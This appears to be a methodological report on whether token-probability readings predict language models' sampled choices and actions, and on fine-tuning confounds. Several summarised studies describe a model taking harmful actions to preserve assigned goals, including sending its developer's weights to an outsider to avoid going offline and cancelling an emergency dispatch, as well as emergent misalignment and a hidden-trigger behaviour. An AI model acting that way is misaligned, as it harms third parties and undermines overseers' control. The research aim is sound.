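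### Which number answers which question

| Question | Quantity to report |
|---|---|
| Which button does the model favour once it has written "press the"? | Logit difference at the differentiating token |
| How often would it choose red if the software allowed only red and blue? | $\sigma(d/\tau)$ for each prompt, then the mean |
| How often does it write exactly "press the red button"? | Probability of the whole string, prefix included, then the mean over prompts |
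| How often does it press red, in any wording and after any reasoning? | Count of sampled responses |
| What does it do at temperature zero? | One greedy response per prompt |
| Did training shift its choice between red and blue, even slightly? | Preference gap |
| Did training make it press red more often? | Difference in whole-string probability, or in counts if the wording varies |

One forward pass can give both the logit difference and the probability of the whole string. Running the model on the prompt followed by "press the red button" gives the probability of every token in that string, as well as the logit of "blue" at the point where the two actions differ.

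## Experiments that compare token readings with sampled behaviour

Several research teams have read a model's answer from its token probabilities and also let the same model write or act. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to disagreement on two thirds of the questions.

### First tokens and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the most probable answer letter at the start of a chat model's reply often differed from the answer the model went on to write. They asked six models 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options shuffled. They then compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified with 99% accuracy. In the Llama 2 family, mismatch rates ranged from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model.

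Some of the mismatch came from openings such as "Sure!" and some from refusals. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the time. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models.

Showing the models a worked example usually widened the mismatch between their first-token probabilities and their written answers. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the letter C had the highest first-token probability in about 85% of Llama 2 70B's replies, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options, so the example distorted the token reading much more than the reply.

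In the follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues used exam questions with four options. Gemma 7B's first-token choices were right 30.2% of the time, not far above guessing, while its written answers were right 50.8% of the time. When the researchers misspelled words, changed the word order or shuffled the options, written answers changed less than first-token choices in models where the two often disagreed. In Mistral 7B, where they disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, both changed by similar amounts. Reading a later token, where Llama 2 and Gemma usually put the answer letter, helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

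These models are now old, and later work suggests that much of the problem was the format of the reply. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and record the option each reply gave. They compared these records with the most probable letter after "Answer:". Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.75 when the prompt left the format open and 0.94 when it told the model to reply with "Answer:" and a letter. Agreement among the human readers was 0.985. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, there was no token reading to compare, because the answer comes at the end of text the model has not yet written.

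If the reply is a single token, reading the token probabilities and sampling the reply are almost the same measurement. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports no significant difference in accuracy between the sampled token and the most probable one for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, although it used only 100 questions.

Token readings and sampled behaviour also need to show a preference gap changing in the same direction. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) measured how changes to a prompt affected which candidate a model rejected. First-token probabilities and written answers showed effects in the same direction in only eight of twelve comparisons.

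Hu and Levy's earlier study, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), is often cited in favour of reading probabilities. It showed that measuring a model's probabilities directly reveals judgements that don't reliably appear in its written answers. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence, or by asking the model which one is correct. The two tests can give different results, and Hu and Levy advise against replacing the probability comparison with the question.

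This is consistent with the findings on chat models. Comparing "A" with "B" after a question measures the model's stated answer, so it has the weaknesses of asking the model as well as those of reading a single token. Hu and Levy's result therefore better supports comparing "red" with "blue" after "press the" in an agent's transcript than comparing two letters after "Which button would you rather press?"

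### Inserting the answer and sampling the action

None of these studies had the model act after it answered. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Brandon Jaipersaud and Elliot Creager, November 2026) has the most direct test of whether an answer token predicts an action. It studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The experiment pairs 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The harmful actions range from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch, which leaves someone to die. Each prompt gives the model a goal, states that the harmful action is the only way to preserve it, and offers two lettered options, to act or to refuse. Each conflict has ten prompt variants, made from five wordings and two option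 orders.

The experiment has two stages, a choice and an action:

1. The prompt ends in "Final answer:", and the researchers read the logits of "A" and "B" there.
2. They write one letter into the transcript as the model's answer. For each prompt variant they do this five times: three times with a letter drawn from the model's own probabilities, once with the harmful letter and once with the refusing letter.
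3. They tell the model to act by calling one of two tools. One carries out the harmful action and the other declines it. The instruction says that the model may follow its earlier answer or reconsider.
4. A fixed rule classifies the response by the tool it calls, so no judge model is involved.

This makes 12,600 responses, of which 2,520 follow an inserted harmful letter and 2,520 an inserted refusing letter. Inserting each letter matters because the model, left to choose, often picks the same one almost every time. If it would write the refusing letter once in 1,000 attempts, sampling would almost never show what it does after that letter.

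After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses (98.5%). After the refusing letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520 (2.8%). Jaipersaud and Creager also fitted a regression that adjusts for the wording and the order of the options and tools, and they use its estimates of 98.1% and 3.4% for prediction.

Let $d$ be the logit of the harmful letter minus that of the refusing letter. Let $q_1$ be the rate of harmful action after the harmful letter and $q_0$ the rate after the refusing letter. A harmful action can follow either letter, so its total probability is

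$$P(\text{harmful action})=q_1\,\sigma(d/\tau)+q_0\,\big[1-\sigma(d/\tau)\big]=q_0+(q_1-q_0)\,\sigma(d/\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. With their estimates this is $0.034+0.947\,\sigma(d/\tau)$. At the temperature of 0.7 that they used, a logit difference of 1.1 gives the harmful letter a probability of 83%, and the formula predicts a harmful action 82% of the time.

One pair of rates, $q_0$ and $q_1$, worked for nearly all the conflicts. Jaipersaud and Creager scored predictions on conflicts they had left out of the fit, using log loss, which is lower for better probability forecasts. The formula lowered the loss by 0.592 per response compared with predicting the same rate of harmful action every time. Letting the two rates vary with the type of goal, the type of harm and the logit difference lowered it by only another 0.013.

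In one conflict, the model can avoid ten minutes offline only by sending its developer's model weights to an unauthorised outsider. The letter for this harmful action had an average probability of 0.84 across the ten variants. In the 30 runs that used a letter drawn from the model's own probabilities, the draw gave the harmful letter 24 times, and the model's action matched the letter in all 30 runs.

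In 135 of the 252 conflicts, the model's own probability of the harmful letter was close to 1, yet after an inserted refusing letter it still declined to act about 97% of the time. The model followed the letter in the transcript even when it would almost never have written that letter itself. The logits predicted the action because they determined which letter entered the transcript, and that letter then determined the action. The result is strong, but it doesn't show whether the same logits would predict an action that the model takes without answering a question first.

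The second stage also made it easy to be consistent, because it described the same two options again, offered one tool for each and came immediately after the answer.

### The same conflicts in other settings

Jaipersaud and Creager then removed the written answer and turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios that contained all the relevant facts. In one version the model chose between two letters, and the researchers read the logits. In another it described its next step in a sentence, and in a third it called one of five tools. They sampled ten responses per conflict for each of the last two versions, and a judge model classified each response as harmful, refusing or neither.

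They also put the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model could take several steps. The table gives the rate of harmful action in each setting and the two shares that multiply to give it: the share of responses that either took the harmful action or refused, and the share of those that took the harmful action.

| Setting | Harmful action | Harmful or refusing | Harmful share of these |
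|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, choice between two letters | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Scenario, free text | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Scenario, tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox, messages open, harmful action pointed out | 45.3% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 25.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 2.8% | 15.8% | 17.6% |

The last column, which counts only responses that settled the conflict, is the fairest comparison because the choice between letters allows no third outcome. The harmful share was 37.5% when the model chose a letter, 52.1% when it wrote a sentence and 84.9% when it called a tool. From the token reading alone, a researcher would have wrongly expected refusal to be more common than harm when the model had tools.

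The scenario itself had a large effect on the logits. Comparing the scenario with the original short prompt, Jaipersaud and Creager fitted the line

$$d_{\text{scenario}}=-7.53+1.10\,d_{\text{short}}$$

On this line, a conflict with a logit difference of 5 in the short prompt has a difference of about −2 in the scenario, so at temperature 1 the probability of the harmful letter falls from 99% to 12%. The order of the conflicts was more stable than the probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two prompts. The short prompt is therefore a rough guide to which conflicts are riskiest, but not to how often the model will choose the harmful option in any of them.

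In the conflict over model weights, the letter for the harmful action had a probability of 0.84 in the short prompt and less than 0.001 in every variant of the scenario. Yet the model took the harmful action in all ten free-text responses to that scenario and in all ten tool calls.

Some of the gap between the lettered and free-text answers may come from how the prompts word the harm, rather than from reading a token instead of sampling text. Both prompts allow the model to refuse, but the lettered question describes the act as transferring proprietary weights "to an unauthorized outside party". The free-text prompt leaves the model to word its own next step, and one of its replies was to send "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel, which is the same act in more innocent words. The scenario does state that nobody outside the company may receive the bundle, but the model has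 to connect that rule to its own action.

The tool-call prompt has a similar problem. It includes a technical note that a "target-harm attempt" counts even if the call is invalid, which may have influenced the model. The experiment shows that these three prompts produce different choices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the response format.

In the mailbox, the rate of harmful action fell as the model had to work out more for itself, reaching 2.8% when it also had to find and open the messages. Most of the final drop came from runs that reached neither outcome. The harmful share of the other runs fell too, but the intervals for both falls include zero when the analysis accounts for how the results might vary with other goals and harms. The judge model was least reliable in the middle setting, where it agreed with a human check on only 6 of 10 runs.

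The 98% result is compatible with the large differences between settings because a model can act consistently with the answer it has just given and still give different answers to different versions of the question. In the two-stage experiment, the model had already written an answer, and its action followed that answer. In the other settings, the transcript contained no such answer, the wording and alternatives differed, and the model sometimes did not know the facts.

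### Choices that change during reasoning

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered all these questions without a separate reasoning stage, but many current models reason at length before they act. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the choice changes during reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, moving left, right, up or down. At each turn it saw the whole grid, reasoned and made one move.

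Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions. At each point they forced the model to choose a move and used the logits of the four directions as its current preference. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, where an even split would give 0.25. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92.

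During the reasoning, the most probable move changed an average of six times before settling, typically about halfway through. Where the researchers could identify an explicit statement of commitment, the most probable move had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. At the last point they tested, the forced choice matched the actual move in every decision.

The perfect match at the end is expected, since by then the model is about to write the move. The low probability at the start is more informative, because it shows that a token reading taken directly after the prompt would have predicted this model's moves poorly.

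Okcu and colleagues also showed that the reasoning text causally affects the choice. They took part of the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt of another decision that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move from the inserted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. They also tested adding one sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. This changed the preferred move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

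This result comes from one small model on a single grid, and finding a route takes more reasoning than stating a preference between two buttons. On a simple question, the preference may settle earlier or never change. A researcher can check this in the same way, by forcing the choice at several points in the reasoning and seeing when the logit difference stops changing sign.

### From multiple choice to open text

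In steering experiments, researchers deliberately shift the model's behaviour, so they can also check whether the shift appears in both token readings and sampled behaviour. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether effects on multiple-choice questions carry over to open text.

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or seeking wealth. On multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the letter that matched the behaviour. On open questions, GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The method that worked best averages the differences in internal activity between paired examples. With this method, replies were rated higher when the model was steered toward a behaviour than when it was steered away, for all seven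 behaviours.

The sizes of the effects match less well. Steering raised the average probability of the letter for the refusing answer from 23% to 88%, the largest multiple-choice effect of the seven behaviours, but moved the rating of open replies by only 0.4 points. The smallest multiple-choice effect, from 32% to 65%, was on choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. The rating for that behaviour moved by 2.66 points, the most of any. Im and Li used different steering strengths and separately built vectors for the two kinds of question, so their results are evidence about the direction of the effect, but the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

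Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found more mixed results in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose steering strengths on multiple-choice questions, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on other tests, then kept those strengths fixed. The effects held up well on new multiple-choice questions. For open text, Raj gave the models 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which came from steered models.

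| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal didn't increase it. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

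The two studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Im and Li compared steering toward a behaviour with steering away from it. Raj's refusal result is also a success by that standard, since 2.51 is higher than 2.25. Only the comparison with the unsteered model shows that half of the effect is missing. This is a reason to sample from the base model too when comparing two fine-tuned models.

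A model's choices can also be consistent without having much effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as which of two policies to adopt. A ranking fitted to these choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices. But when the researchers promised a highly ranked outcome as the prize for good writing, judges preferred the result to writing done for a low-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to try harder, judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

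### Three fine-tunes measured both ways

Few studies directly compare log-probabilities with sampled behaviour across several fine-tunes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) includes enough numbers to make this comparison. It studies emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

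The experiment measured misalignment in two ways. The first used pairs of fixed replies to the same prompt, one aligned and one misaligned, and scored each by its average log-probability per token. It subtracted the aligned reply's score from the misaligned reply's, then subtracted the same difference in the base model. A positive result means that training made the misaligned reply more likely relative to the aligned one. This method is related to the token reading, but it scores whole replies. The second used eight sampled replies to each of 168 other prompts, and a judge model decided which were misaligned.

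| Measurement | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift per token, 50 pairs used to develop the method | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Shift per token, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned replies when sampled | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

Both measurements show that training had an effect. The log-probabilities moved toward the misaligned reply in all three fine-tuned models, and all three often wrote misaligned replies when sampled.

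The fixed replies are much less useful for comparing the fine-tunes with one another. The financial fine-tune wrote misaligned replies 7.7 percentage points more often than the medical one, a difference of 0.36 in log-odds. On the validation pairs, their average shifts per token differed by only 0.006. That would add up to 0.6 over a 100-token reply, but ten pairs are far too few to establish the difference. The sports fine-tune had the smallest shift on the 50 development pairs, yet it wrote slightly more misaligned replies than the medical one.

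The match may be weak because the medical fine-tune wrote all the fixed replies, which may have favoured its own style, or because the two measurements used different prompts. With three fine-tunes, each from a single training run, even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence.

The sign of the score is also an unreliable guide to sampled behaviour. On nine test prompts, the medical and sports fine-tunes scored the aligned reply slightly higher than the misaligned one, by 0.009 and 0.022 per token respectively, but 38.9% and 41.7% of their sampled replies to the same prompts were misaligned. The score compares only two of the many replies the model could produce when sampled.

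Log-probabilities and sampled behaviour matched better for changes within each fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir identified attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that seemed to contribute to the misalignment, and replaced the output of some of them with the base model's. On the nine test prompts, replacing three heads lowered the preference for the misaligned reply by 0.057 in the medical fine-tune, 0.120 in the financial one and 0.100 in the sports one. Replacing five heads lowered the rate of misaligned replies by 16.0, 38.2 and 30.6 percentage points respectively. The sets of heads differ and there are only three cases, so this only hints that log-probabilities track changes to one model better than differences between models.

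### When a token reading predicted behaviour

Token readings predicted a model's behaviour when the model was about to write one of the answers at the point where the researcher read the logits. In Molfese and colleagues' study, fixing the reply format raised agreement between token readings and sampled answers. Researchers can check whether the format has worked by adding up the probabilities of the answer tokens. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labels its options "1" and "2" and reports that these two tokens had nearly all the probability in every model.

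Any reasoning also had to be finished, or at least far enough along for the preference to have settled. In the grid experiment, the move that was most probable near the start of the reasoning often wasn't the one the model eventually made.

Token readings predicted an action as well as an answer only when the answer was already in the transcript and the action followed directly, with the same alternatives. Jaipersaud and Creager's 98% figure applies to this case. An agent that is asked which button it prefers and then has to press one is in a similar position. If the agent instead comes across the panel during a longer task, the closest evidence is the results that changed with the scenario, the response format and the facts available.

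When researchers changed the prompt or the form of the response, the ranking of the cases or the direction of an effect sometimes stayed the same, but the rates changed. No study here supports using a token reading from a short question to estimate how often an agent will act in a different setting.

A researcher can test a particular reading with 1,000 sampled responses, 20 for each of 50 prompts, by checking whether the prompts with higher logit differences also have higher rates of the action. Each rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so this test won't detect a small preference gap, but it will expose a reading that has little to do with what the model does. The responses should come from every fine-tune in the comparison, sampled in the setting the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, with that setting's tools and any reasoning left in.

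## How fine-tuning can move a token without changing the choice

Suppose a control panel has a red button that stops a machine and a blue button that keeps it running. After fine-tuning on safety manuals, a model's logit difference for red over blue rises. The manuals may have made the model more inclined to stop the machine, or they may have mentioned red emergency buttons so often that "red" became more likely wherever a colour could come next. Either change would raise the logit difference at the differentiating token, so measuring that token alone can't distinguish them.

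### What cancels between two fine-tunes

For a model $m$ and a prompt $x$, the logit difference can be written as

$$d_m(x)=p_m(x)+t_m(x)$$

where $p$ is the preference between the actions and $t$ is the token bias, meaning anything that favours one word over the other whatever the buttons do. Averaged over the same prompts, the preference gap between a fine-tune $F$ and its control $C$ is then

$$\bar d_F-\bar d_C=(\bar p_F-\bar p_C)+(\bar t_F-\bar t_C)$$

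A bias that both fine-tuned models share cancels when we compare them. For example, the base model's logit for "red" might be 0.6 higher than for "blue" only because "red" is a more common word. If both fine-tuned models keep that bias, each model's own reading is off by 0.6, but the gap between the two models is correct. If one training run changes the bias, the change stays in the gap and looks like a difference in preference.

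Two fine-tunes of the same base model can end up with different letter biases. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 8B toward their two levels of risk aversion without penalizing it for favouring a letter. On identical portfolios, their scores imply that one letter led the other by at least 0.83 on average in the fine-tune with low risk aversion, but by only about 0.01 in the other. The base model's figure was 0.33. Adding penalties for such leads to the training objective reduced the 0.83 lead to about 0.01.

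A shared bias also fails to cancel if training stretches the logits. Buchanan and Foster trained three models toward the same risk aversion but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The scales they measured were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. So for the same pair of portfolios, the third model's logit difference should be about four times the first's, even though both were trained to make the same trade-off between risk and return. To check for stretching, a researcher can plot the fine-tune's logit difference against the control's for each prompt. A slope above 1 suggests stretching, and a constant offset suggests a shift toward one token or one action.

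### Words that rise on unrelated text

*Diff Mining* describes a method for finding the tokens whose logits rise after fine-tuning. The method runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web passages and subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists.

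The cake-baking model mentioned earlier is Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts about baking. On web text that has nothing to do with cakes, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions. The logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection with baking, was higher at 20,179. On average, "cake" rose by 2.94 and "Applied" by 0.67, so the log-odds of "cake" over "Applied" rose by 2.27, which makes the odds almost ten times as high.

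It is hard to guess from the training topic which tokens will move. The most frequent entries on the cake model's lists were "Technique" and "professionalism". In a model trained on cakes and computer code, one group of raised tokens was almost all in capitals, which the paper traces to the headings of the training documents. "RED" could therefore shift by a different amount from "red". Fine-tuning also lowered some tokens, so a gap in favour of "red" can come from a drop in "blue".

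### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for the same effect inside the model. They compared the internal activity of 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject or task, with that of the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Of the 20 tokens most closely associated with the average difference, between 20% and 80% were relevant to the training subject, depending on the kind of fine-tune and the model. An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the results identified it for 39%.

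Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted the training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better.

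Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents shrank the traces considerably. Adding two unrelated documents for every training document mostly removed them, but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no trace. This token bias is therefore especially likely to be a problem in experiments like the one with the safety manuals, where all the data is on one subject.

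A control fine-tune doesn't solve the problem by itself. Training a control only on gardening books leaves its own trace, and subtracting the control's reading from the other model's removes neither trace. A better control would be trained on the same manuals, with the instructions about stopping machines removed and the colour words kept at the same frequency. Taking the same reading from the base model also helps show whether the gap comes from the fine-tune or from the control.

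### Why some fine-tunes act like one added vector

One explanation for these traces is that training sometimes adds nearly the same values to the model's activations on every text. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 12B fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option in a scenario, or to always choose the safe one.

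Researchers applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line. In the model trained to choose safely, the tokens most closely aligned with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one that involved a hidden trigger.

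*Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that if a layer computes $Wh+b$ from its input $h$, adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $m$ gives $Wh+b+mv$, which is the same as changing the constant $b$ to $b+mv$. That constant is added whatever the text is about, so changing it could make words about caution more likely even in an account of a sea battle.

But this doesn't mean that the two answer tokens shift equally on every prompt. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the LoRA addition as a sum of steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input:

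$$\Delta h=\sum_i v_i\,(c_i^{\top}h)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, but its strength depends on $c_i^{\top}h$, which measures how strongly the current activity $h$ matches a learned pattern $c_i$. The same direction can therefore be strong on one prompt and weak on another. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of their vectors using a measure that ignores length, so the vectors could still differ greatly in strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) adds that fine-tuning and steering can compute different functions, so a steering vector cannot replace every fine-tune.

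Even a vector of fixed strength can affect prompts differently, because later layers combine it with the rest of the text. In the task with the hidden trigger, Wang and colleagues trained one vector and added it at the last token of every prompt. On almost all new prompts of the same kind, the model then chose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option when it was absent.

### Behaviour tied to the training format

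Sometimes a fine-tuned model behaves differently only when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with security flaws. They asked the resulting models everyday questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and measured how often the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. The rate stayed below 0.4% with up to 90% insecure code in the mixture. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

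A cue in the subject matter can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip. A cue doesn't need to mean the same thing as the one used in training. Some GPT-4.1 models trained under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" also showed the trained behaviour under "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

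These are counts of replies, but the replies come from the logits, so a token reading presumably depends on format in the same way. A model fine-tuned on safety manuals might show no gap after a user's question in a chat and a large one after "In an emergency, the operator should press the". In the second case the model may only be continuing the text the way manuals usually do. The researcher should take the reading in both formats and report the two results separately, since an average would hide the difference. The control's training data should also have the same format as the fine-tune's. Otherwise the test prompt will resemble only one model's training data.

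### Subtracting the shift on neutral prompts

The most direct check is to measure the logits of the same two tokens in prompts where nothing is at stake, for example after "The front door of the house was painted" or on a panel where both buttons only switch on a lamp. Tang, Anand and Paulo did something similar when they measured animal names on arithmetic prompts.

Suppose training raises the logit difference for red over blue from 0.2 to 0.9 on prompts about stopping the machine, and from 0.1 to 0.6 on neutral prompts. Then

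$$\Delta p=\Delta d_{\text{choice}}-\Delta d_{\text{neutral}}=0.7-0.5=0.2$$

and at most 0.2 of the 0.7 is left to attribute to the choice. Without the correction, the odds of red appear to have doubled ($e^{0.7}\approx 2.0$). After it, they have risen by a factor of about 1.2. To compare a fine-tune with a control, the researcher makes the same subtraction in each model, measuring both changes from the base model, and then takes the difference.

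The subtraction assumes that training moved the token bias by the same amount on choice prompts and neutral prompts. If the bias moved by only 0.3 on the choice prompts, the preference for red accounts for 0.4 of the rise. If it moved by 0.8, that preference fell by 0.1. So 0.2 is an upper limit on the increase in preference only if the bias moved at least as much on the choice prompts as on the neutral ones.

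The shift is probably not the same on every prompt. Buchanan and Foster estimated Qwen3 8B's average bias toward the first option as +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on pairs drawn at random from the same range. *Diff Mining* describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned that automated graders prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On multilingual text, "green", "blue" and many other colour words were among the tokens that rose most often, but the list of about 50 tokens for English web text contains no colour words. Neutral prompts should therefore match the choice prompts in language, format and position, and preferably in the few words before the answer.

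The correction also adds noise. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, then with 40 choice prompts and 40 neutral ones, the corrected value of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.38. The uncorrected value of 0.7 looks far more reliable, with a standard error of 0.06.

Subtracting can also remove some real preference. *Diff Mining* includes a model that learned a preference for cats from number sequences, much as Tang, Anand and Paulo's students learned theirs. In this model, "cats" and "kitten" rose on unrelated web text. The general rise and the preference probably have the same cause, so a neutral-prompt correction would remove part of the effect under study. The corrected number is best understood as the part of the shift specific to the choice. The uncorrected number better predicts which of two buttons called red and blue the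 model will press, because a model that writes "red" more often, for whatever reason, will press red more often.

### Changing the words

The other controls keep the choice and change its connection to the tokens. The most informative is to swap the meanings, so that the blue button stops the machine in half of the prompts. With the same hypothetical model, the logit differences for red over blue might be:

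| Prompts | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stops the machine | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Blue stops the machine | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing at stake | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A stronger preference for stopping raises the first row and lowers the second, while a stronger bias toward "red" raises both. The change in preference is therefore half the difference between the first two changes, $(0.7-0.3)/2=0.2$, and the change in bias is half their sum, 0.5. Here the neutral prompts give the same estimate of the bias. When the two estimates disagree, the one from the swap is more reliable because it measures the bias on the choice prompts themselves. However, it assumes that the bias is the same whether "red" means stop or not. That assumption could fail if the manuals taught the model that red always means stop, so the researcher should also ask the model which button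 stops the machine.

*RBCorr* (2026) relies on a similar balance, estimating a model's bias from a set of questions in which each answer is correct equally often.

A second option is to give the actions new names, such as "button 4" and "button 7". Training should have barely changed the new tokens' logits relative to each other on neutral text, and the researcher should also swap which name goes with which action. If the gap disappears under the new names, the model may have been favouring the word "red", or it may have learned to favour red buttons whatever they do. Both count as token bias here because the test is meant to measure a preference about stopping the machine. Testing whether the model favours red buttons themselves requires a different design, such as one that describes the colours without naming them.

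The last control is to measure the same choice with a second pair of words. We can ask the model whether the operator should stop the machine and compare the logits of "Yes" and "No". Shi pooled this pair with "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable", but word pairs should be measured separately here, because a shift in only one pair suggests that training moved the words rather than the choice. The second pair shouldn't be near-synonyms of the first. Training that raises "stop" may well raise "halt" too, just as the direction in Wang and colleagues' safe model matched words for caution and reduction in several languages. Half of the questions should be about whether the operator should leave the machine running, so that "Yes" doesn't always mean stop.

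## How to judge a small gap against variation between fine-tunes

Suppose a researcher scores the right tokens, balances the labels and corrects for any general rise in "red", and the safety-trained model's lean toward stopping the machine is still 0.3 greater than the control's. The safety manuals may have caused this gap, but two fine-tunes trained on the same data with different seeds also differ a little. If such pairs often differ by 0.3, the gap is little evidence that the manuals had an effect.

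### Why the fine-tune is the unit of replication

Biologists have struggled with the same problem for about a century. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of testing whether male mice have heavier brains than females. A researcher could get ten measurements by weighing five males and five females once each, or by weighing one male and one female five times each. The second set can't show a difference between the sexes, because it contains only one mouse of each. Giving 1,000 prompts to one safety-trained model and one control has the same flaw, because it tests only one model of each kind.

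Lazic and colleagues distinguish the experimental unit, which the researcher independently assigns to a treatment, from the observational unit, which the researcher measures. Only experimental units count toward the sample size. In a fine-tuning study, the researcher assigns each training run to safety manuals or control data, so each fine-tune is an experimental unit and each prompt is an observational unit. Treating observational units as independent experimental units is called pseudoreplication. In a sample of 200 animal studies, 46% made this mistake, 22% counted the right unit, and the rest didn't report enough to tell.

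Whether one fine-tune is enough depends on the claim. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model artifact, which is one set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tune is concerned with an artifact, so it needs only that fine-tune, and only the prompts are a sample. The claim that training on safety manuals makes models readier to stop machines is about a procedure, so testing it requires several fine-tunes.

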